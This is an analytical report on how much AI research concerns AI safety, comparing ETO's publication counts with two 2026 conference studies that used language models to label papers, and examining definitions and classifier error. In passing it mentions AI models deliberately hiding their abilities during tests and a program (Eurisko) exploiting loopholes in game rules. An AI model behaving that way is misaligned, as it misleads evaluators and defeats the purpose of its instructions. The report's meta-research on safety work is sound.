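The estimates for 2019–2024 are based on ETO's article count for each country and that country's percentage of the world total. The United States has 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total. Since the unrounded share could be anywhere from 20.5% to 21.5%, the total must be between about 55,000 and 57,700. Germany's 2,588 articles, or 5%, lower the upper limit to about 57,500.

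The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives 1.8 to 1.9 million articles. This fits a remark in ETO's announcement that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research. Dividing the safety total by the total for all AI research gives a safety share of 2.9% to 3.2%. By comparison, ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models for the same years and about 23,000 on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles.

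Calculating a worldwide growth rate for 2019–2024 would require yearly counts. The country tables give each country's growth and six-year total, but not how many articles it published in 2019 or 2024.

### What the 2% measures

A growth figure of 315% means that there were 4.15 times as many safety articles in 2022 as in 2017. Semafor, which had the study before other news outlets, described this correctly as more than quadrupling. Over the same years AI research as a whole grew by 121%, or to 2.21 times its earlier size. The effect on the share follows directly:

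share in 2022 ÷ share in 2017 = 4.15 ÷ 2.21 = 1.88

Safety's share of AI research therefore rose by almost 90% in five years, so it can't have been 2% throughout.

A yearly share is the number of safety articles in one year divided by the number of AI articles in that year. A pooled share divides the totals for the whole period, so it is an average of the yearly shares weighted by the number of AI articles in each year. ETO doesn't specify which kind of share its 2% is, but its figures strongly suggest a pooled one. Dividing 30,000 safety articles by 1.2 million AI articles gives 2.5%, and since both totals are rounded, the exact share could easily be slightly lower and round down to 2%.

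ETO's figures for robotics are a better test, because robotics grew much more slowly than AI as a whole. ETO counts about 185,000 robotics articles for 2017–2022, which is 15.4% of the 1.2 million AI articles, and reports a share of 15%. If it had used only 2022, the share would have been closer to 13%. The published shares for computer vision and language processing are also within about a percentage point of the shares calculated from pooled counts.

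ETO's posts do not give yearly shares. Assuming that safety research and AI research each grew at a constant rate between 2017 and 2022, the published totals and growth rates imply the following:

| Year | Safety articles | AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,200 | 130,000 | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 2,900 | 152,000 | 1.9% |
| 2019 | 3,900 | 178,000 | 2.2% |
| 2020 | 5,100 | 209,000 | 2.5% |
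| 2021 | 6,800 | 245,000 | 2.8% |
| 2022 | 9,100 | 287,000 | 3.2% |

Growth was certainly less even than this, so the figures for individual years are rough, but the near-doubling between the first year and the last does not depend on the assumption of even growth. By 2022, then, the headline figure of 2% was probably off by a third or more as a description of current research.

False positives could mean that the real rise was steeper. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 1% of all non-safety AI articles as safety articles every year. Then about 1,300 of the 2,200 safety articles in 2017 would be false positives, and about 2,800 of the 9,100 in 2022. Without them, the count would rise sevenfold, from about 900 to 6,300, instead of fourfold. This error works in the opposite direction to the bias from using publication year as a clue, and ETO's published figures are not enough to determine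 which is larger.

### Why the share seemed to stand still

*Still a drop in the bucket* reports that AI safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023, but made up only about 2% of AI research. ETO explains the small share by the growth of AI research as a whole, although safety research had been growing much faster. The share also changes slowly because each edition pools six years of papers, five of which it has in common with the previous edition.

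Even so, the second 2% is hard to reproduce. For 45,000 articles to be less than 2.5% of the total, the total for 2018–2023 would have to exceed 1.8 million AI articles, but ETO had counted 1.2 million for 2017–2022. Replacing 2017 with 2023 can't account for the extra 600,000 if 2022 had fewer than 300,000. Either ETO also raised its count for earlier years, or "about 2%" loosely described a share closer to 3%. The second explanation is somewhat more likely. The estimate for 2019–2024 is 1.8 to 1.9 million, and the 2018–2023 total should have been smaller because AI output was still growing.

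Safety's share of AI research probably kept rising after 2022. Nine countries appear in ETO's top ten for both safety research and AI research, and in all nine, safety articles increased faster than AI articles between 2019 and 2024. If the worldwide share also rose throughout that period, it was above 3% in 2024.

Researchers could replace these estimates with real yearly shares by using a dataset CSET has released, which gives the AI and safety classifiers' results for individual works in OpenAlex, though OpenAlex is only one of the sources in ETO's corpus. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) also gives yearly totals for AI research, using CSET's data for 2016–2024. These totals are less suitable as a denominator because Our World in Data calculates its world total from the figures for individual countries, so an article with authors in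 two countries can be counted twice.

### Changes in the data and other gaps

Comparisons between editions are risky because the corpus changes. In December 2024, according to Aiken and colleagues, it held over 260 million publications from six databases, including Web of Science. ETO's current documentation lists five databases, without Web of Science. In October 2025, ETO also updated its data sources and the software that matches authors to organisations.

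Such changes can substantially alter the counts. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30% of 45,000 safety articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. The 2019–2024 edition has only 11,829, even though the new period replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. A fall in research output can't explain that drop, so ETO must have removed articles from the corpus, changed how it assigns them to countries, or both. The increase in the total from 45,000 to about 56,000 may also understate or overstate the field's growth.

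Within one edition, the most recent year is likely to be incomplete, which lowers the measured growth rates of both safety research and AI research. The ratio between them is less affected if safety papers reach the databases about as quickly as other AI papers.

ETO's language rule excludes articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract. This affects the counts of both AI research and safety research, so the effect on safety's share depends on whether safety is more or less common in the excluded articles. For many of the remaining articles, the classifier has only a title in English. In the corpus as a whole, 68% of articles have an English title but only 41% have an English abstract, so at least 27% have an English title without an English abstract. A title such as "Learning from noisy labels" may be enough to identify a paper on robustness, but a paper on reward hacking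 with a more playful title would be easy to miss.

Research that companies keep private is missing altogether, and ETO cannot estimate how much of it there is. Semafor pointed out that OpenAI didn't show up as a major contributor in the first edition, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said that more and more of the company was thinking about safety.

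## Safety papers at the leading AI conferences

ETO's classifier covers publications of every kind from around the world and uses the broad sense of safety. Two studies from 2026 instead cover only leading conferences and use the narrow sense. Both used a language model to read the title and abstract of every accepted paper. In both studies, safety research made up less than 1% of the papers in 2020 and more than 6% in 2025.

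### Two counts made with a language model

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) presents the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset of 55,794 papers. It contains every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, limited to misalignment and the risks of highly capable ("frontier") systems
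- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety research. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. The Tracker's creators have published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each paper, so readers can check any label.

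Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 into almost the same four classes. Their ten conferences are the Tracker's three, AAAI (a general AI conference), three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO).

Silva and Oduro labelled the papers in two stages. In the first, a cheap model assigned each paper to a class. They told it to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because a paper dropped at this stage could not be recovered later. This left 3,172 candidates for safety and 5,202 for ethics. In the second stage, a related model followed a much longer prompt of about 4,100 words, with worked examples of borderline cases. It scored each candidate 1 if the safety or ethics concern was a side note, 2 if it was one of several equal goals and 3 if it was the main goal. Removing the papers that scored 1 left 2,182 safety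 papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

### The rise in safety's share

| Year | Tracker, three conferences | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021 and 2022 | 79 (0.8%) | 126 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | not covered |

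The table combines 2021 and 2022 because Silva and Oduro don't give separate safety counts for those years. The figure of 126 is their total minus the counts for the other years.

The shares are very close, although they come from different sets of conferences. For the three conferences in both studies, the number of accepted papers is identical in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and differs by one in 2024. But Silva and Oduro do not report yearly safety counts for those three alone, so the comparison has to use their figures for all ten. The two studies' safety counts for the three could therefore differ even though the overall shares are close.

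The two studies are also not fully independent. Both used DeepSeek models and similar class definitions. Silva and Oduro's 19 safety topics are the Tracker's 17 plus two more. A mistake these models tend to make under these definitions would show up in both counts.

The Tracker reports a 25-fold rise from 2019 to 2026, but this multiple depends on a count of nine papers in 2019. If the model had found 14 that year, the rise would have been 16-fold. The 2026 figure is more reliable. It excludes NeurIPS, but the three conferences have had similar safety shares. ICLR and ICML accepted about 70% more papers in 2026 than Silva and Oduro counted for them in 2025, so safety's share rose even as the conferences grew quickly.

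Silva and Oduro report that ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout the period. Safety papers overtook them in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. The gap was wider at the seven machine learning and language processing conferences, which accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers rose more than 3.5-fold in both studies, while the conferences grew by about a third. The following year, the number of safety papers at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences rose by 702, compared with 420 the year before, but their share rose by slightly less than it had the year before.

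Silva and Oduro note that the timing fits accounts in which safety became an institutional force in 2023. The spread of language models probably also played a large part. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) examined 80,814 papers from five conferences, including the Tracker's three. The number of papers with "language model" among their extracted keywords was below 340 a year through 2022, then rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

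The surge in language-model research therefore began about a year before the jump in safety research, but it doesn't account for the whole rise in safety work. From 2023 to 2025, language-model papers rose from 8% to 19% of Khanbayov and Kurban's collection, a 2.4-fold increase, while safety's share grew about fourfold in the other two studies. Unless the different mix of conferences explains the gap, safety also became a larger part of the work on language models.

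The narrow definition also contributes to the jump. Silva and Oduro classify defending a language model against attack as safety research, but defending an image classifier as reliability research. A researcher who moved from image classifiers to chatbots would therefore have started writing safety papers, perhaps with much the same methods. Some of the new safety papers may come from such moves, but neither study tracks individual researchers.

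### How far the labels can be trusted

The Tracker's creators adjusted their prompt until the labels fitted their criteria, but they report neither precision nor recall. The false-positive rate for 2019 was at most 0.33%, because the model labelled only nine of that year's 2,701 papers as safety research. If the same rate applied to all papers from 2025, about 40 of the 744 labelled as safety research would be false positives. The rate could be higher in 2025, because many more papers now deal with language models and resemble safety research. The 2019 count also doesn't show how many safety papers the model missed.

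Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples of papers with a second model, Gemma 4, from a different family. They measured how well the two models agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two labellers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper in the first stage 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed on whether a paper passed the second stage 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46 because most candidates pass, so two models would often agree by chance. The figures imply that Gemma would have passed roughly nine in ten candidates, compared with 77% for the model used in the study.

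One of the two authors then judged the cases where the models disagreed. On the first-stage decision, she agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. In all 18, the study's model had kept a paper she would have dropped, but the second stage is meant to remove such papers. On the second-stage decision, she agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so these tests do not measure the precision or recall of the final count either.

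The choice of cut-off has a large effect on the growth rate. Silva and Oduro report that the first-stage share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year, and conclude that the upward trend doesn't depend on the screening. Both shares rose by about six percentage points, but the final share grew 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the first-stage share grew only fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%.

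### What the safety papers are about

| Main topic | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
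| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such topic | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such topic | 13 |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Scalable oversight covers ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, and control covers ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Agent foundations is theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason and act.

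Interpretability is the largest topic in both studies, but the studies show different trends. In the Tracker's data, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and the small topic of monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% by 2025, while work on attacking models, defending them and controlling their behaviour rose from 18% to 60%.

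The disagreement probably comes from where each draws the line between safety and reliability. Silva and Oduro exclude robustness research on narrow vision models but include interpretability research, even on toy models, if it gives general insight into how models reason. Both rules make interpretability look larger in the early years. The Tracker has more than twice as many papers on adversarial robustness from fewer conferences, though over a longer period, which suggests that its model excluded fewer of them.

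The early percentages are also based on very few papers. The topic's share fell from 56% in 2020 (19 of 34 papers) to 33% in 2025 (about 417 of 1,282), but its number of papers grew more than twentyfold. Agent foundations went from six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025, though Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared" because its share of safety papers dropped from 18% to under 1%.

They also point out that control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for only 28 papers (1.3%), although catastrophic risk is the field's main public argument. The same four topics account for 101 papers (4.3%) in the Tracker. Both figures count each paper only under its main topic, so a red-teaming paper that tests whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon could be counted under red-teaming instead.

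### The case for a separate narrow category

Silva and Oduro point out that a narrow category matches AI companies' safety policies and keeps general improvements in reliability from counting as progress on safety. They plan to release the labels for the reliability class too, so that anyone who prefers a broader definition can add that class back.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences for keywords, using a broad definition of safety that includes discrimination, hate speech, harmful content, malicious use and false information. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. This broad share rose by a third, while the Tracker's narrow share rose sixfold, from 1.0% to 6.1%. Anyone looking only at the broad count would have missed most of the growth in research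 on misalignment and frontier systems.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, used software to sort 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into more than 300 topics by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. They report that safety and robustness topics grew most steeply, but give no count or share for them. Their data for 2025 are incomplete. For 2020, they have only 264 papers from a group of five conferences that includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, though those three alone accepted 3,669 papers that year. This shortfall exaggerates growth since 2020 in topics common at the five conferences.

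### Whose harms the narrow definition leaves out

Silva and Oduro adopted the narrow definition to criticise it. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he stood for all humanity, and casts Black people in particular as less than fully human. In their view, the prevailing definition of AI safety does something similar. Most companies' safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. The frameworks influence which tests researchers build, and the tests influence what gets funded and published. Harm to Black people is therefore classed as "bias" rather than safety, however severe it is. Examples of such harm include the error rates of facial analysis software and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care.

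They set out three expectations and the results that would have contradicted them. One was that research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety research appears. Of the 254 papers they classify as focused on race, 139 (55%) appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all papers. Another 85 appeared at language processing conferences and 30 at machine learning conferences. Research on race grew from 17 ethics papers in 2020 to 69 in 2025, somewhat faster than the conferences as a whole.

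A second expectation was that safety researchers would study models rather than people. About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Around 1% of safety papers use data from human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. Only 0.8% of safety papers examine deployed systems and 0.4% include an audit, compared with 5% of ethics papers in each case. These differences matter for the argument because audits and studies of people and deployed systems are important sources of evidence on harm to Black communities.

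The third was that papers would describe racial harm as an ethics problem rather than a safety problem. Only 3 of the 254 papers on race describe the harm in safety terms. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, 6 of them only as a feature of a dataset, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

The definition accounts for part of this, because it assigns most papers on social bias in language models to ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and say they rely on three measures that do not depend on a paper's class: how often safety papers mention race, which vocabulary papers use for racial harm, and where papers on race appear. But the first does depend on class, because the sorting rule has already sent most papers on racial bias to ethics. The second is not fully independent, because the prompt gave each paper's class before the question about its vocabulary. The third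 provides the cleanest evidence.

They also found that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. This finding needs similar care because their rules exclude abstracts that refer only to catastrophic risk or to "harmful content". A paper about preventing a disaster that could kill millions would not count as mentioning harm to people unless it also described a more specific harm.

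The counts also lack a suitable comparison group. Silva and Oduro compared safety with ethics, a field defined by its concern with harm to people, and did not code the reliability and general machine learning papers for race. If those papers mention race as rarely as safety papers do, the pattern is common to technical AI research in general. Titles and abstracts also cannot show whether a paper breaks down its results by race in the body of the text.

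Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest other reasons why some harms get little attention. Among 18,000 papers from 2025, they found only 10 on harms to thinking and mental health, such as losing skills or becoming addicted through heavy use of chatbots. They think that researchers favour problems that show up in a model's output and are easy to label, and that academics follow the industry's priorities. They acknowledge that these reasons are based largely on their own perceptions. The preference for easily labelled outputs could also explain why safety research includes few studies with people, even if researchers made no judgement about whose harm matters.

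Even so, the counts support a more limited version of Silva and Oduro's argument. They found papers showing that toxicity filters, methods for making models less toxic, and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, but the papers were presented and published as ethics research. Someone who read only papers that fit the narrow definition of safety would probably miss them.

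### What acceptance data miss

Both counts cover only the main conference programmes, so they leave out preprints, company reports and workshops such as "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", held at ICLR in 2026. The Tracker's creators say that much safety research appears in such places, and they recommend reading their figures as a measure of how far safety has become part of mainstream AI research rather than of the whole field.

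The gap is clearest for control. The Tracker has only nine papers with control as their main topic from eight years of conferences. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a hand-checked survey of research agendas, lists 22 papers on control on its page *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*. The survey has a broader scope but still misses some work because, as Arb Research admits, it mostly captures research developed enough to write up as a paper.

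Nobody has yet calculated a comparable share for preprints. *The Guardrail*, a website, uses a language model to pick out safety papers from arXiv every day, because its creator found the volume overwhelming to follow by hand. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with one version of the model and switched to a cheaper one when its creator realised how many papers there were. About 70% of the labels come from the cheaper model, so a trend based on them could partly reflect the switch.

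Rejected papers are missing too. The Tracker's three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and safety's share of accepted papers depends on reviewers as well as on what researchers submit:

share of accepted papers = share of submissions × (acceptance rate for safety papers ÷ overall acceptance rate)

Neither study gives the acceptance rate for safety papers. Suppose that in 2020 reviewers accepted 15% of safety papers and 25% of all papers, and that by 2025 both rates were 25%. Safety papers would then have made up about 1.2% of submissions in 2020 and 6.1% in 2025, a fivefold rise, while their share of accepted papers in the Tracker rose almost ninefold.

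## How the definition of safety research changes the count

ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research, while the AI Safety Research Tracker, presented in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, put it at 8.3% for 2026. The Tracker's figure is about four times as high, even though its definition of safety research is much narrower. The two counts also differ in corpus, years covered and classifier errors.

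### Years and corpus

ETO's first 2% figure pools the years 2017–2022, before most of the growth at the leading conferences. Pooling the yearly counts from the two conference studies over similar periods changes the comparison:

| Study | Definition and corpus | Up to 2022 | Up to 2024 | Latest single year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | broad, AI articles of all kinds | about 2% (from 2017) | about 3% (from 2019, estimate) | not published |
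| The Tracker | narrow, three conferences | 0.7% (from 2019) | 1.9% (from 2019) | 8.3% (2026) |
| Silva and Oduro | narrow, ten conferences | 0.7% (from 2020) | 1.8% (from 2020) | 6.4% (2025) |

The broad definition gives the larger share in similar years. Changing only the period, from the pooled years to 2026, raises the Tracker's figure from 1.9% to 8.3%.

Safety's share of AI research depends on the corpus used as the denominator. ETO's corpus includes AI research from every discipline, and roughly a tenth of it has a medical application by ETO's generous criterion, which counts an article as medical if medicine is among its three highest-scoring subjects. Removing all these articles would raise safety's share for 2019–2024 from about 3.0% to at most 3.4%, and by less if some of them are safety articles. The denominator also depends on how AI research is defined, and ETO's *New features*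 notes that there is no universally accepted way to identify "AI articles".

Three figures for 2022 make it possible to separate the effect of the corpus from that of the definition, at least roughly:

- With a broad definition and the whole AI literature, the share was about 3%, if ETO's counts grew evenly.
- With a broad definition and leading conferences, it was 9%, according to Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword search.
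- With a narrow definition and leading conferences, it was 1.0%, according to the Tracker.

Counting only papers at the leading conferences roughly tripled the share classed as safety research, and narrowing the definition then cut that share to a ninth. These factors are crude, because Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad definition differs from ETO's and keyword searches misclassify some papers. By 2025, the broad share at the conferences was only about twice the narrow one (12% against 6.1%), because research on language models had brought many more papers within the narrow definition. As a result, a narrow count at a few top conferences can now give a higher share than a broad count of the whole literature.

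A high share can still mean few papers. For 2019–2024, the Tracker has 585 safety papers and ETO has roughly 56,000.

### Six papers under three sets of rules

The table applies each study's rules to six invented papers.

| Paper | ETO | The Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence of an image classifier against doctored pictures | Yes | Unclear | No (reliability) |
| An audit of a hiring program for racial bias | Yes | No (ethics) | No (ethics) |
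| A feature-attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's answer | Yes | Probably not (explainability) | Usually not (reliability) |
| A study of how a language model stores facts internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A research agenda for AI alignment | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| A forum post on agent foundations | No (outside the corpus; topic unclear) | No (outside the corpus; topic counts) | No (outside the corpus; topic counts) |

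Only the language-model study counts as safety research under all three sets of rules. It is unclear whether the Tracker would include the image-classifier defence. Its safety class covers highly capable systems, but its largest safety topic in 2020–2022 was adversarial robustness. Few researchers were attacking language models then, so the Tracker probably included some papers on ordinary classifiers.

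Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a feature-attribution method could count as reliability, safety or ethics research. It is reliability research if it explains a finished model's individual answers, safety research if it gives general insight into how models reason, and ethics research if it helps people understand decisions made about them. Silva and Oduro also divide privacy research, classing work on training a model without exposing personal data as ethics and work on extracting such data from a large language model as safety.

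Silva and Oduro have no rule on research agendas, but they have categories for conceptual analysis and for papers that rely on argument alone. An agenda on the risks of advanced AI would probably count if one of the ten conferences they cover accepted it.

The forum post is missing from all three counts because of where it appeared. Both conference studies treat agent foundations as a safety topic, so the same argument could count if it appeared as a conference paper. ETO might still leave it out, since ETO is less likely to count work that mainly reframes a problem.

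### Recounting one corpus

The cleanest way to measure the definition's effect would be to label one whole corpus several times, changing only the definition. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is Silva and Oduro's comparison of their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had studied some of the same conferences.

Roytburg and Miller selected papers with a keyword list, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper's main contribution as ethics or safety. Their definition of safety included robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own corpus and agreed with 81% of the ethics labels. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled safety, Silva and Oduro had classified only 27% as safety, with 32% in general machine learning, 31% in reliability and 10% in ethics.

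Silva and Oduro say that the papers in general machine learning use safety vocabulary in another sense, and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example. Other researchers might count some of these papers as safety research, since safe reinforcement learning was prominent among the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected by reading.

Differences other than the definition also affect the comparison. It covers only papers that passed Roytburg and Miller's keyword list, and the two studies used different models and instructions. The Silva and Oduro labels used here come from their first, more inclusive stage, so their final count would agree even less with Roytburg and Miller's. The broader collection also does not contain all of the narrower one. Only about 680 of Silva and Oduro's 3,172 safety candidates are among the matched papers, partly because Roytburg and Miller's data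 lacked the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML.

Silva and Oduro's published counts allow another test, which keeps the corpus and the labels fixed and changes only which categories count as safety:

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of 69,290 |
|---|---|---|
| Only control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk | 28 | 0.04% |
| Their safety papers without alignment training | 1,784 | 2.6% |
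| Their safety papers | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| All safety candidates from the first stage | 3,172 | 4.6% |
| Their safety and ethics papers together | 6,408 | 9.2% |

The highest share is more than 200 times the lowest, although both cover the same years and the same papers. Adding the reliability class would raise the highest share further, but Silva and Oduro do not report the size of that class. Other researchers could do this recount with the Tracker's public data, which use almost the same four classes.

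Some people define the field by affiliation. The Tracker could retrieve the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026, and 150 of them had a link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. Counting only papers with such a link would lower the 2026 share from 8.3% to about 1.3%, though the Tracker warns that its search missed some affiliations.

### Classifier error

Even with an agreed definition, classifier errors can make the measured share of safety papers several times too high. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 papers contains 200 safety papers, or 2%. A classifier with 90% recall finds 180 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also wrongly labels 490 of the other 9,800 papers as safety. The study then reports 670 safety papers, or 6.7% of the corpus, although only 27% of those 670 are about safety.

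Researchers who know both error rates can correct the result. The observed share is the sum of the safety papers found and the other papers wrongly included:

observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02, which recovers the true 2%.

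The corrected share depends heavily on the estimated false-positive rate. An estimate of 4% would give a true share of 3.1%, and an estimate of 6% would give 0.8%. Misjudging recall matters less here, since using 80% instead of 90% gives 2.3%. To measure a false-positive rate of 5% to within one percentage point, the researchers would have to check about 1,800 randomly chosen papers that are not about safety.

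ETO reports recall but not the false-positive rate across AI research as a whole. Its first edition counted 30,000 safety articles among 1.2 million, or 2.5%. With its measured recall of 79.8%, the true share would be:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 0.6% |

The rate of about 13% implied by ETO's validation set would produce a negative share, which is impossible. This is a sign that the error rates come from papers unlike those in the corpus.

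Classification errors distort the estimated share of safety papers less when such papers are common. If the model had a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, correcting for its errors would lower the Tracker's 2026 figure only from 8.3% to 8.2%. The same rates can't apply to 2019, when the model labelled only 0.3% of papers as safety, because a 1% false-positive rate would by itself have produced a higher figure.

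The equation also shows why growth in percentage points is more reliable than growth expressed as a multiple. If the error rates stay constant, the false positives largely cancel when one year's share is subtracted from another's:

change in observed share = (recall − false-positive rate) × change in true share

If the true share in the example rose from 2% to 10%, the observed share would rise from 6.7% to 13.5%. The observed increase would be 6.8 percentage points instead of 8, but the share would appear to double when it had grown fivefold. This may help explain why Silva and Oduro's first-stage and final shares both rose by about six points but grew by very different multiples.

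A classifier's measured error rate depends partly on the definition of safety research, because measuring error requires a correct label for each paper. ETO's two groups of annotators disagreed on a quarter of the articles they both labelled, so some of what ETO counts as classifier error must come from uncertainty about what the definition covers.

Silva and Oduro found two kinds of mistakes when they checked their first stage. Some of the papers that their model wrongly kept used "bias" in its statistical sense, and keeping them was a mistake under any definition of safety research. Others were about the security of narrow models, and ETO would probably count many of those as safety research.

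Changing the model made less difference than changing the definition. When Silva and Oduro gave the same instructions to a second model, the share of papers kept as either ethics or safety rose only from 12.1% to 12.5%, though both models could be making some of the same mistakes.

### When safety methods become ordinary engineering

A fixed definition of safety research can produce a misleading trend because the research it covers changes. Preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer, is now a routine step in building chatbots. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, still lists its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a safety topic. But a team that makes this training cheaper may simply want a better, less expensive product.

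As noted earlier, arXiv papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Suppose all other safety research grew fourfold over that period, from 500 papers to 2,000. If the RLHF papers counted as safety research, the field would have grown about sevenfold, from 525 papers to 3,777. Much of the extra growth could come from ordinary product development.

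Applying today's definition to older papers creates the opposite problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that older technical agendas treated robustness as part of safety, and they describe their own definition as the dominant institutional one at the time of writing. Their count of 34 safety papers in 2020 is therefore the number of papers from that year that fit a 2026 definition. A researcher working in 2020 would probably have counted many papers on image classifiers too. A higher count for 2020 would make the thirteenfold rise in safety's share look smaller.

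The field's vocabulary also changes. Aiken and colleagues warn that keyword searches can become outdated, and a trained classifier can too. ETO described its safety classifier in mid-2023, and its labelling rules rely heavily on words and phrases. Papers on newer topics, such as models that deliberately hide their abilities during tests, may use terms that were rare in the articles on which those rules were based. If ETO has not updated the rules, its recall may have fallen in recent years, which would make its figures understate growth.

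Asking how central safety is to each paper removes some of this drift. Silva and Oduro drop papers in which safety is only a side note, so their second stage should exclude a paper on faster preference training that never mentions safety. But their method relies on abstracts, and authors can add a sentence about safety when the subject becomes fashionable. Reporting yearly counts by topic, as the Tracker's website does, lets readers remove a topic once they no longer consider it safety research.

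### Research that also makes systems more capable

Preference training is also dual-use research, meaning work that makes a system both safer and more useful. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that research into safe AI development can have this double effect. Its researchers sorted 80 papers into 11 categories by reading their titles and abstracts, and chose the best match when a paper fitted more than one. This count shows what the companies were working on, but it doesn't measure how much safer any of the papers made their systems.

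Neither ETO nor Silva and Oduro exclude a safety paper just because it might also improve capabilities, but both exclude most research that helps safety only indirectly. For example, ETO wouldn't normally count a more efficient training algorithm, even though better accuracy can make a system more reliable.

A stricter study could exclude all dual-use work, but researchers would have to predict how other people will use each result. For example, an interpretability method that shows why a model makes mistakes can help an engineer fix dangerous behaviour or raise the model's score on a commercial task. Interpretability and alignment training make up about half of the safety papers in both conference studies, so excluding them could remove about half of the total.

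Research done for other reasons can also matter for safety. *Unintentional AI safety research* gives the example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that exploited a loophole in the rules of a role-playing game and won the US national championship in 1981 and 1982. Safety researchers now call this specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. A definition of safety research based on motives would exclude Lenat's work, but one based on content might include it. The post proposes searching AI research systematically for more such cases. Such a search would add papers to the early years and make the field's growth look less steep.

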